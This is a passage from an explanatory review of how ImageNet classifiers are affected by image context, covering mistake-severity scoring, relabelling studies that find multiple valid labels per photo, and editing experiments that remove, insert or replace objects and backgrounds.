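Of the confusions that small crops made worse, about 53% were fine-grained, 21% co-occurring, 16% ambiguous and 10% unrelated. These figures exclude animal classes, such as siamangs and malamutes, because those labels contain more mistakes.

The scheme also uses similarity in meaning as a proxy for similarity in appearance. Kirichenko and colleagues count towels and pillows as unrelated, but note that such pairs share simple visual features. Judged by appearance, this confusion belongs in the same category as pans and woks. They count tobacco shops and barbershops as fine-grained, although the two are similar partly because of their setting. They acknowledge that the boundaries between types are loose, and the table supports this, since the unrelated pair has a slightly higher WordNet similarity than the co-occurring one.

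The remedy used by Kirichenko and colleagues supports the idea that the errors come from interactions between classes. Other researchers had earlier removed random cropping for the classes that were losing accuracy, which made the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used larger crops for 50 classes that the network had begun to wrongly assign to images more often. Accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while average accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.1 points.

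### Mistake severity

*Mistake severity* grades every error with a class tree, so there is no need to decide which classes to merge. An error's severity is the height of the lowest common ancestor of the true and predicted classes, and a model's score is the average severity of its errors.

For siamangs, "gibbon" is an error of height 1 and "chimpanzee" one of height 2. Suppose the six other wrong answers in the matrix are household objects, each an error of height 10. The average severity of the 30 errors is then (8 × 1 + 16 × 2 + 6 × 10) / 30, or 3.3.

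The organisers of the ImageNet competition also used a hierarchical score of this kind in the early years. They dropped both it and top-1 because neither changed the ranking. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) revived the idea in *Making Better Mistakes*. They compared well-known networks from several years and found that newer networks made far fewer errors, but that those errors were about as severe as the errors of older networks.

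They then tried to train classifiers to make milder errors. One method, *soft labels*, replaces the single correct answer with a distribution that gives some probability to related classes. For a siamang photo, most of the probability might go to "siamang", some to "gibbon" and less to "chimpanzee". On a 608-class part of ImageNet, a strong version reduced the average severity of errors from 6.97 to 6.62 but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.3%. If correct answers count as zero, average severity over all images rose from 2.20 to 2.47. On iNaturalist, a collection of photos of plants and animals, a mild version reduced the average severity of errors from 2.43 to 2.35 with no loss of accuracy.

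The training worked much less well when the researchers shuffled the tree at random. This suggests that networks can learn to make milder errors only if the tree roughly reflects how similar the classes look.

Later studies showed that average severity is misleading on its own. If the imaginary model mislabelled 20 more siamangs as "gibbon", its accuracy on siamangs would drop from 70% to 50%, but its average severity would improve from 3.3 to 2.4. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) reports this pattern in networks trained with strong versions of the methods of Bertinetto and colleagues. These networks made about as many severe errors as an ordinary network, but many more mild ones. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) therefore also compares the number of errors at each level of the tree.

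A related score averages the distances of a model's first *k* guesses. Sani and Anand (2025) point out in *Hier-COS* that this score ignores the order of the guesses. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a perfect list of 20 guesses and the same list in reverse both score 2.06, although the reversed list puts the right answer last. They propose a score that compares the order of the guesses with the order in the tree.

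In *LCA-on-the-Line*, Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024) used the severity of a model's confusions to predict how well it copes with unfamiliar kinds of image. They reasoned that a network recognising ostriches by their long legs and necks will tend to confuse them with flamingos, while one that relies on grass may confuse them with lions. A model's average severity on ordinary photos might therefore show whether it relies on surroundings in a way that will fail on other kinds of image.

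The tested models were 36 trained on class labels and 39 trained with text, including CLIP. The distance between the true and predicted classes is the *information content* of the true class, which is higher for more specific terms, minus that of their lowest common ancestor. The table shows R², the share of the variation in accuracy on each test set that a linear fit explains, with either ImageNet accuracy or ImageNet severity as the predictor.

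| Test images | From ImageNet accuracy | From ImageNet severity |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 (new photos much like the originals) | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 | 0.92 |

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained on labels had 73.3% accuracy and a mistake severity of 6.54, while CLIP's ResNet-50 had 57.9% and 6.33. On ObjectNet, CLIP's ResNet-50 was more accurate, at 39.8% against 31.6%. Trees that Shi and colleagues built by grouping similar image features worked almost as well as WordNet for ObjectNet, but less well for ImageNet-A.

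These correlations are weaker evidence about context than they may seem. Within each family of models, ImageNet accuracy predicted performance well on most of the test sets. Error severity is the better predictor because it fits both families on one line, but the families differ in training data and method as well as in any reliance on grass. A mild error can also come from the surroundings, as when a model labels a malamute as a husky because of the snow around it.

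### Fine-grained tests of recent models

Researchers now apply the tree-based scores to CLIP-style models. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) tests prompts in which a language model contrasts a class with related ones. For example, a prompt for the northern fulmar, a seabird, describes it as smaller and stockier than an albatross. These prompts led to fewer severe errors than other ways of writing prompts on ImageNet and on sets of food, bird and human-action images. On a set of scene images, they led to slightly more errors than a competing method at one of the severe levels.

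*Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Hierarchical Prompt Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) study image–text models that represent hierarchies in curved space. Both count the steps along the tree from the true class to the predicted one, which is four steps for a siamang labeled as a chimpanzee. The second also reports how often the two classes share an ancestor at a fixed level, which is close to accuracy after merging. In the ape matrix, 70% of siamang photos would count as correct if the prediction had to match the exact class, 78% if any lesser ape counted and 94% if any ape did.

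For multimodal language models, the broadest recent test covers living things. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models, with 3.75 to 38.4 billion parameters, on 100,000 photos of 3,403 species from ten groups of organisms. The models had to name each organism at ranks from phylum down to species. Accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum to 12% for the full scientific name. Larger models were more accurate mainly at the broad ranks.

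The researchers compared these general models with BioCLIP-2, a CLIP-style model for biology. At the rank of class, which separates birds from mammals, BioCLIP-2 scored 87.4% and the general model in the comparison scored 73.1%. For scientific names, the scores were 54.4% and 26.9%. Some of that gap may reflect BioCLIP-2's familiarity with the photos, which come from its training collection, TreeOfLife-200M. A low score for scientific names can also mean a model recognises the animal but can't match it to its Latin name.

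Rayeed and colleagues also asked for the same organism's common name both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with four options, to separate recognition from recall. They drew the three wrong options at random from the same biological class, so the wrong options for a warbler are three other birds.

The choice of wrong options largely determines what such a question measures. A model that can tell only that the animal is a bird would score 100% if the other options were a fungus, a beetle and a fish, but 25% by guessing if they were all birds. A model that knows 12% of the names and guesses the rest would score 34% with four equally plausible options, and 56% if it could always rule out two of them. Even options from the same class, such as birds, can be easy to rule out, since the warbler question could include a duck and an ostrich. Kisel and colleagues avoided this problem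 by choosing wrong options that another model tends to confuse with the right one, which led to lower scores.

Rayeed and colleagues also tested whether models could tell individual animals apart. They showed the models two photos side by side, of whale sharks, belugas, hyenas, leopards, or zebras and giraffes, and asked whether both showed the same individual. In the hardest version, they used DINOv2 embeddings to select photos of different animals that looked alike in pose, lighting, background and coat tone, and photos of the same animal that looked as different as possible. Only the markings indicated the right answer. Of the 18 models, 17 scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging by overall appearance would produce that result, because the pairs were selected to make it misleading. Overall appearance includes the background, so the test cannot determine whether similar coats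 or similar surroundings misled the models.

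## Images that contain more than one correct answer

Some answers that lower a classifier's accuracy score are correct, such as "frisbee" for the second malamute photo. They count as errors only because the label names a different object in the photo. A researcher has to check whether such an answer is wrong before attributing it to distraction or to a resemblance between classes.

### Why one label is often not enough

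ImageNet's labels come from search queries, and nobody asked the workers who checked the photos to name the other objects in them or say which object stood out. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes a photo labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence, which are both ImageNet classes. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, describe a photo labelled "picket fence" that has a groom, a suit and a gown in the foreground and the fence behind them.

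Copies of the same photo show how arbitrary the choice of label can be. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation images that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, each with a different label there. They had lists of valid labels for 331 of the training copies, and in 219 of those cases the training label was valid too.

A single object can also fit several labels. "Laptop" and "notebook" are near-synonyms. "Tusker" means any animal with visible tusks, so an African elephant with tusks belongs to two classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of a woollen cardigan, which fits both "cardigan" and "wool".

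Other labels are wrong. One photo labelled "bee" shows a bee-fly, which is a fly. Volkov and colleagues traced a photo labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected it to "sidewinder", a snake that looks almost the same to non-experts.

For a few photos, nobody can determine which label is correct. Volkov and colleagues discuss two such photos, both showing white cream on skin. A festival crowd suggests body paint in one and a beach suggests sunscreen in the other, but either label could fit either photo.

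### Effects on measured context sensitivity

Unlabelled objects are most common in cluttered photos, which researchers also use to study context. A classifier that recognises every object, but names one at random when a photo contains two, would score 100% on photos of single objects and 50% on photos of pairs with only one object labelled. Context objects would appear to reduce its accuracy even though all its answers were correct.

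A model can also raise its score without recognizing objects any better, by learning which object the annotators tended to choose. ImageNet has a class for the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, and another for military uniforms. Photos that show both are usually labelled "pickelhaube". A model that always predicts "pickelhaube" for these photos will match more labels, even where people would say that the uniform is the main object.

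### The relabelling studies, 2017 to 2024

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, examined the mistakes of four convolutional networks. They showed each misclassified validation photo and the network's predicted class to five online workers, and asked whether that class was relevant to the image. A prediction counted as correct if at least four workers said yes. This lowered the top-1 error of ResNet-101 from 22.7% to 9.5% and that of the smaller ResNet-18 from 31.4% to 17.9%. The ranking of the four networks did not change.

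Those reductions are probably too large. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) found that people accept too many labels when they judge each one in isolation. Someone shown a malamute and the label "husky", for example, may well say yes. For nearly 40% of photos, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. Stock and Cisse also reviewed only the networks' mistakes, so they still counted a network as correct when it agreed with a wrong label.

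Tsipras and colleagues had workers label ten photos from each class in two rounds. Workers first screened candidate labels one at a time. Other workers then saw the remaining candidates together, chose one label for each distinct object and picked out the main object. Top-1 accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on photos with several objects than on the rest, but the gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the photo counted as correct.

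A photo with four valid labels gives a classifier four ways to be right. Volkov and colleagues later found that accuracy stays roughly level as the number of valid labels rises. GPT-5.4, a multimodal model from OpenAI, scored 77.9% on photos with one label and 79.0% on photos with six or more. They suggest that crowded scenes are harder, which cancels out the advantage of having more correct answers. Clutter can therefore interfere with classification even when accuracy doesn't fall.

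The study also provides good evidence that models learn the annotators' habits. In 650 of the 2,156 photos with several objects, most workers chose a main object other than the labeled one. Models still gave ImageNet's label for these photos far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random, which a tendency to pick the most prominent object can't explain.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set. They used six models to generate candidate labels and kept the original label wherever all six models' predictions matched it. Five workers judged each of the other 24,889 photos, seeing up to eight candidate labels at once. The new labels, called ReaL, cover 46,837 photos. The researchers discarded the remaining 3,163, which were left with no label.

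With ReaL, a prediction is correct if it matches any valid label. Among the less accurate half of the models tested, each extra percentage point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with an extra 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy. Among the more accurate half, the figure was 0.51 points. The models ranked mostly the same on both sets of labels, but some gaps narrowed. Noisy Student was 0.83 points ahead of BiT-L on the original ImageNet labels and 0.01 points ahead on ReaL. Both models' predictions were correct more often under ReaL than the original ImageNet labels were.

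Beyer and colleagues attribute part of the difference to models learning which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. They compared each model with a hypothetical oracle that picks at random from all of an image's valid labels. For photos of convertibles, which often include a visible car wheel or grille, the oracle would match ImageNet's label 73% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 98% of the time. The gap was even larger for "desktop computer". Some of this is reasonable, since most people would also say "convertible" before "car wheel". The 650 photos are stronger evidence because ImageNet's label for them differs from the one people chose.

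In Shankar and colleagues' study, three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 photos. About half of the photos came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later test set that other researchers built by the same procedure. Accepting any valid label raised the models' accuracy by a median of 8.9 points over top-1 accuracy and changed few of their rankings. Top-5 accuracy was too high by a median of 7.4 points. For example, ImageNet has five turtle classes, so a model with five guesses can name them all.

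These labels also help explain why models do worse on ImageNetV2. Even the best models lost 11 points of top-1 accuracy there, but the loss was 5 to 8 points when any valid label was accepted. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a higher share of photos with several labels. That is consistent with the smaller loss but doesn't explain the remaining 5 to 8 points. The five trained people whom Shankar and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2 scored within a point of their ImageNet accuracy.

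Vasudevan and colleagues used the same labels to study a Vision Transformer with three billion weights, which appeared to make 676 mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them and removed 298 because the prediction was valid, the photo was unclear or the original label was wrong. That left 378 mistakes and raised accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. A stronger model, Greedy Soups, went from 341 mistakes to 249. Even the careful labels omitted some correct answers, because no earlier model had given them. For one photo of a yellow car, the model answered "taxi". The panel recognised a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same model of car.

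In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of review and applied it to 962 models. Their program first removes errors caused by overlapping classes, then those where the predicted label fits another object in the image. It sorts the rest by cause and assigns the mildest when several fit. Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

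The number of errors due to missing labels first rises with accuracy and then falls. A weak model often predicts an object that isn't in the photo. A better model more often predicts one that is present but not labelled, so it makes more of these errors. The best models increasingly predict the labelled object, and Peychev and colleagues attribute this to the models exploiting biases in the labelling.

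### The 2026 re-annotations

The newest labels come from a group in Prague. In a March 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the photos of 625 classes, leaving out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify. Volkov and colleagues finished relabelling all 50,000 validation photos in August. They trained seven annotators in-house, gave each of them small groups of related classes, and had them draw a box around every object that stands out at first sight.

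The Prague group found that about 12% of the original ImageNet labels are wrong: 3.8% of photos contain no ImageNet class, 5.5% have a single different correct label, and 2.8% have several correct labels that don't include the original. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in 1,500 photos, or about 0.3%. Some of the difference probably comes from the standard applied. A label can look acceptable by itself even when the full list contains a better one, and the Prague group also rewrote class definitions to fit the photos.

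The share of photos with several valid labels varies widely between studies:

| Study | Validation photos examined | Several valid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and Cisse | Mistakes of four networks | Not reported |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.2% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | 37.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% |

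Vasudevan et al. and Peychev et al. built on the labels from Shankar et al., so they have no separate figure for the share of images with more than one correct answer. That share depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image. The Prague annotators first tried to label every visible object, including wheels and socks only a few dozen pixels wide, but stopped because the result depended on each person's patience.

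Multimodal models gain the most from the new labels. In the March study, the accuracy gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, the best conventional classifier tested, shrank from 13.7 to 7.7 points. Some of this narrowing was automatic, because the scoring accepted any answer for photos with no valid class. The August study excluded those photos, and GPT-5.4 still gained 5.1 points, to 77.6%, while EVA-02 gained 0.05, to 91.4%. The top two models kept their places, but EfficientNetV2, another conventional classifier, fell from third to fifth as two versions of SigLIP2 overtook it.

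On photos where the original ImageNet label was wrong and only one other label is valid, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although EVA-02 is far more accurate overall. EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's labels and has probably learned some of their mistakes. The new labels may also be slightly biased towards models like CLIP, because annotators saw a CLIP model's top 20 predictions while they worked.

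Test sets derived from ImageNet also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues took photos on which GPT-5.4 and a SigLIP2 model agreed and counted how often their shared answer contradicted the label. It did so for 14.8% of these photos in ImageNet-A, compared with 2.6% for ImageNet photos of the same classes under the new labels. They treat the difference as label errors. This estimate may be too high, because ImageNet-A consists of photos that classifiers got wrong, and the two models may make the same mistake more often on such photos.

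In August 2026 the annotators were still going through the photos a second time, and the researchers expected only minor changes. The new labels cover only the validation set, and most research still uses the original labels for the 1.28 million training photos.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels 400 cluttered photos and gets 300 right, for a top-1 accuracy of 75%. In 40 of the 100 errors, the predicted label correctly describes another object in the photo. Counting those answers as correct raises accuracy to 85%. If the classifier also scores 85% on photos of single objects, this removes the 10-point gap between the two kinds of photos.

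The table divides the other 60 errors, which are still unexplained, in the proportions that the panel of Vasudevan and colleagues found for 378 mistakes.

| What the answer names | Errors |
|---|---|
| Another valid object in the photo | 40 |
| A class similar to a valid label | 38 |
| A class similar to an object that ImageNet has no class for | 9 |
| Something absent that the surroundings suggest | 8 |
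| Something the object resembles because it is an unusual example of its class | 5 |

A researcher who attributed the first and fourth rows to context would blame it for 48 of the 100 errors. Excluding predictions that were actually correct, context explains 8 of the remaining 60 errors and similar classes explain 47. Context could explain a larger share of errors on cluttered photos, since the panel's proportions come from one strong model and from photos of all kinds. The automatic method of Peychev and colleagues isn't a reliable check on this. Of the 52 errors that the panel blamed on misleading surroundings, it put only 7 in the same category.

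### When accepting any object is too generous

The 40 true answers may still include failures. The answer "frisbee" does not help a vet's assistant who wants to know a dog's breed. The malamute looked the same in both photos but the label changed, which is context sensitivity by definition. A rule that accepts any object present would score both answers as correct, so it can hide the effect that a study of distraction is meant to measure.

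A classifier is not at fault for choosing a different object from the one the user meant if the target can't be determined from its input or the task. This common argument is right for ImageNet, where the only indication of the target is a search query that the model never receives. It does not apply when the task makes the target clear, as in an app for identifying dogs. In the worked example, context could be responsible for between 8 and 48 of the errors, depending on what the user asked.

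### Three ways to score cluttered photos

*Multi-label scoring* counts a prediction as correct if it names any valid object in the image. It is suited to checking whether a model's answers are true, and it works with any classifier. However, the labels need regular updates because new models keep predicting valid ones that annotators missed.

*Pointing to the target* means specifying one object and accepting only its label, but it is difficult to decide which object to specify. Size is a poor guide. People often don't regard the largest object as the main one, and on photos with several labels, EVA-02 named the largest object only 59% of the time but some valid object 91% of the time. Volkov and colleagues also asked annotators to mark objects that people notice immediately. On 323 photos with several labels where all the marked objects shared one label, the multimodal model Gemma 4 scored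 82% and EVA-02 scored 74%, although EVA-02 usually scores higher. The difference is about 25 photos, so it needs confirmation on a larger set.

Cropping can also specify the target. Volkov and colleagues cropped 38,628 regions that each contained exactly one annotated object, and EVA-02 classified 78% of them correctly. But cropping removes the competing objects, so this result measures recognition rather than resistance to distraction. Testing for distraction requires marking the target and leaving everything else in place.

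In *Having Second Thoughts?*, Lee and Vijayan (2024) use the classifier's prediction to choose which part of the image to check. A second program finds the object that the classifier named, and the classifier then labels that region again. In one test set, six of the serious errors that passed this check were photos that contained both the labelled object and the predicted one. The check can confirm that a photo contains a frisbee, for example, but not that the user was asking about the frisbee.

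In multi-label classification, the model decides separately whether each class is present, so nobody has to choose a single target label for the image. If another object distracts the model from a malamute, for example, the error is a failure to detect the malamute. Training this way also slightly improves ordinary scores. When Beyer and colleagues replaced softmax with separate sigmoid decisions in a ResNet-50, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.8% and its ReaL accuracy from 82.9% to 83.9% with the same length of training.

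Asking about each class separately doesn't stop a model from confusing similar classes, and complete labels are expensive. ImageNet's validation set would need 50 million yes-or-no answers. COCO already has nearly complete labels for its 80 categories, so a researcher can test whether a model still reports a dog beside a frisbee without penalising it for also reporting the frisbee.

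## Measuring sensitivity by editing the image

Comparing photos of dogs beside frisbees with photos of dogs alone does not isolate the effect of the frisbee, because the dogs differ too. A leaping dog may be blurred or half turned away. Editing avoids this problem. Researchers keep the target object, change something else in the photo and compare the classifier's outputs. Context sensitivity is the size of the change:

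$$\text{sensitivity} = S_y(x) - S_y(x')$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $x'$ is the edited one and $S_y$ is the score for the target's class. A positive result means the original surroundings support the correct class more than the new ones do.

Many studies instead report the drop in accuracy over a whole test set, which can hide part of the effect. If an edit changes 15 out of 100 answers from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 10 points although 20 answers changed.

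Researchers use four main kinds of edit, and each can have side effects.

| Edit | Example with the malamute | Possible side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Removing | Paint out the frisbee | An artificial patch where the frisbee was |
| Inserting | Paste a cat onto the lawn | Cut edges, and hidden parts of the scene |
| Replacing | Move the dog to a kitchen | Cut edges, wrong lighting, a new size or position |
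| Adding noise | Put random specks on everything except the dog | Lower image quality in that region |

### Removing a context object

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from COCO photos one at a time. They cut each object out along its outline and filled the hole using an *inpainting* network, which generates plausible background. They then tested a multi-label classifier built on VGG-19, an older convolutional network. This kind of classifier scores each class separately, so a high score for "monitor" doesn't by itself lower the score for "keyboard".

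Their test rests on a simple requirement. A photo that still contains a keyboard should get a higher keyboard score than the same photo without the keyboard, whichever other object is missing. For a photo $I$ with target $c$, this means

$$S_c(I-o) \ge S_c(I-c) \quad \text{for every context object } o$$

where $I-o$ is the photo after the removal of object $o$. The strict violation rate is the share of photos in which at least one context object breaks the rule. A milder version compares $S_c(I-c)$ with the average score over all the context removals. The strict rate gives crowded photos more chances to fail, since a photo with eight context objects has to pass eight comparisons.

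The classifier broke the strict rule in 34% of cases and the milder one in 24%. It could score well on a class by ordinary measures and still break the rules. For computer mice, its average precision (a summary of precision across all levels of recall) was 0.88 out of 1, but it broke the strict rule more than 90% of the time. It apparently recognised many mice by the equipment around them.

In one photo, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and the monitors present, but 1.99 with the monitors removed and the keyboard present. The sigmoid function converts these logits to 99% and 88%, so with a 50% threshold the classifier would report a keyboard in both versions, incorrectly in the first. A violation shows that the context outweighed the object, but it does not always mean that the classifier would miss the object.

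Some dependence on other objects is reasonable. Shetty and colleagues also tested a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. Removing a plant changed how well the model marked the pot in 50% of photos, often because it relabelled the pot as a trash can, which an empty pot resembles more than a planted one does. Removing a car changed the results for the road in 21% of photos and for the sidewalk in 22%, which is harder to defend.

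### Inserting an object

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects from one COCO photo into another and tested detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, on the edited images. When they moved an elephant around a photo of a living room, a detector missed it in many positions and labeled it a chair in one. In some positions the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book.

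Across 29 photos, the inserted object disturbed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. Detection counted as disturbed when the boxes from before and after the insertion overlapped by less than half on average. The figure fell to 4.5% when the researchers excluded positions where the inserted object covered part of another object. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering objects, which would make them harder to recognize even for a program that ignored context.

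In one example of how the remaining effect can arise, a detector labeled a partly hidden cat a zebra. It still mislabeled the cat when everything outside the detection box was blanked, but labeled it correctly when the non-cat pixels inside the box were blanked too. Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

These results are only indirect evidence about classifiers because they come from detectors, which also delete boxes that overlap too much. A change to one box can therefore cause a chain of changes in others. Copying an object to another place in its own photo caused similar errors, so unfamiliar combinations of objects don't fully explain the results.

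### Replacing the background: ImageNet-9

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created an influential early test that replaces image backgrounds. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from photos of the same class or of a random class. Another version keeps only the background, covering the object with a repeated strip of its surroundings.

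The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two ResNet-50 networks. One learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other learned only the nine broad classes.

| Test images | Trained on 1,000 classes | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background of the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

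Guessing would score 11%, so both networks got some information from the background alone, but the network trained on nine classes got much more. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained most of the difference.

In the same study, 87.5% of the cut-out objects had at least one available background that made a network answer with the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, and trying more backgrounds can only raise it. The most misleading insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

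The other result is that a network classified 35% of images correctly with their original background but incorrectly with a random one. Some of these images may not have needed the original background, because a random background adds misleading context and cut edges as well as removing helpful context. The 35% figure comes from a network trained on the small nine-class set. For the network trained on 1,000 classes, the accuracies in the table imply a share between 20% and 24%.

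Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, report 82.9% accuracy for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 74.8% on ImageNet-BG, whose images have replaced backgrounds. When they trained the network with a loss that penalises any contribution from outside the object, accuracy rose to 75.8% on ImageNet-BG but fell to 81.9% on ImageNet. One would expect the drop on ImageNet if some of the context had been useful.

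### Adding noise to one region

Adding noise to an image leaves every object in place. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), Moayeri, Pope and colleagues added random noise either to the object or to everything else, and compared how much each harmed classification. They used outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photos, which they sorted into ten classes such as ship, bird and truck.

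A plain difference between the two accuracies would be unfair to models that cope unusually well or badly with noise of any kind. Suppose a model scores 90% with a noisy background and 80% with a noisy object. Its average is 85%, so the gap could not have exceeded 30 points (100% against 70%). Another model scores 60% and 50%. Its gap is also 10 points, but with an average of 55% the gap could have reached 90. *Relative foreground sensitivity* (RFS) therefore divides the gap by its largest possible value:

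$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

Here $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ is accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ is their average. A score of 1 means that, given the model's overall robustness, only noise on the object lowers accuracy. A negative score means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does. The two models score 0.33 and 0.11.

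Models usually had positive scores, but the scores varied greatly by class. For many photos of ships, noise on the background did more damage than noise on the ship, and heat maps of the influential pixels highlighted water and coasts. ResNets trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes had the lowest scores, well below those of ordinary ResNets. All the models were at least 90% accurate on clean images, so large differences in ordinary accuracy don't explain the gap.

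Equal noise on every pixel adds up to more noise in a larger region, which could make large backgrounds look too important. The researchers repeated the analysis with the same total amount of noise in both regions and got similar results.

Researchers can also add noise to a particular part of the context. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) reports the resulting drop in accuracy for several classes. Noise on the fingers in photos of band aids lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 42%, and noise on the other keys in photos of space bars lowered it by about 46%.

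Space bars are also one of the 15 classes in Hard ImageNet, the dataset on which Janouskova and colleagues found that cropping reduced accuracy. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi chose these classes in *Hard ImageNet* (2022) because a network's five most influential features for each class all corresponded to something other than the object. Results on this dataset therefore show how strong context sensitivity can become, and are not typical of ImageNet.

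The researchers removed the objects in three ways: painting the object grey, painting its whole bounding box grey to hide its shape, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the photo. With all three methods, a Vision Transformer called DeiT still predicted the missing object's class more than half the time, several times the rate for more typical classes. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) was often negative, indicating greater sensitivity to the background than to the object.

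The objects in Hard ImageNet are small and often far from the centre. Standard preparation trims the edges of a photo before classification, and in some of these photos it removes the object completely. A network can then match the label only by using the surroundings, even though nobody has edited the image.

Replacing an object's surroundings hurts classification more than degrading them. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) found that a ResNet-50 lost 10.0 points on average when they replaced the context in ImageNet-9 photos, but 2.5 points when they added fog, snow, blur, noise or coarse pixels to it. Blurred water still looks like water, so a model can still use it. Tests that degrade the context may therefore underestimate how badly a model would fail in a new setting. However, the comparison exaggerates the difference because only the replacements involved cutting out the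 object.

### Grading the mismatch: ImageNet-OOC1k

A random background may suit an object nearly as well as its original one, or not at all. Bersch and colleagues created ImageNet-OOC1k to measure what happens between these extremes. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photos with an inpainting network, checked each result by eye, and built a library of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. Each background keeps the class of the object removed from it, so a farmyard that contained a hen remains a "hen" background.

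For each background, the researchers ranked the object classes by how far their classifier weights were from those of the background's original class. On the hen background, other birds get low ranks. The main experiment used 260 backgrounds, with up to four objects from every class on each, for a total of 953,862 images. The researchers chose each object's size and position at random within set limits, regardless of its rank.

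All 35 models tested, including convolutional networks, Vision Transformers and a CLIP model, became less accurate as the distance increased. Top-1 accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25, with an average drop of 14.5. Top-5 accuracy fell too, so the correct class often dropped out of a model's top five predictions.

The backgrounds were informative even without an object. Six representative models named the missing object's class for 13.3% of the empty backgrounds, compared with 0.1% for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing one, nearly nine times the share expected by chance. Some of the others correctly described the scene, such as "seashore" for a coast. That answer would also count as an error if an object were pasted onto the coast, so the accuracy figures are partly affected by the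 same labelling problem as ordinary cluttered photos.

The object still provided most of the information. On plain black, white or noisy backgrounds, accuracy was only about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photos.

### Objects that the patches identify and the final answer misses

A model may fail on a mismatched background because it never recognises the object, or because it recognises the object but gives the background too much weight. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 patches. They applied the model's final classification layer to each patch's embedding separately, a technique called the *logit lens*. This gives every patch its own predicted class, which they compared with the model's prediction for the whole image.

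A model error counted as "found but lost" if at least 20 patches predicted the correct class. In a sample of 75,000 images, the model classified 57.2% correctly, and 14.1% were found but lost, which is about a third of its errors.

In 98.7% of the found-but-lost errors, the correct class was among the model's top five, usually in second place. In clear successes, the number of patches classified as the object grew to about 142 by the end of the network, but in found-but-lost cases it stopped at about 54. The CLS token, which summarises the whole image, moved closer to the correct class until the last layer and then moved away from it.

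To test whether the lost information was recoverable, the researchers swapped the model's first and second choices when the two logits were close, the patches supporting the second choice formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were not too similar. This corrected 4,705 answers and made 456 correct ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same images, so this gain is probably an overestimate. With the same thresholds, four other Vision Transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

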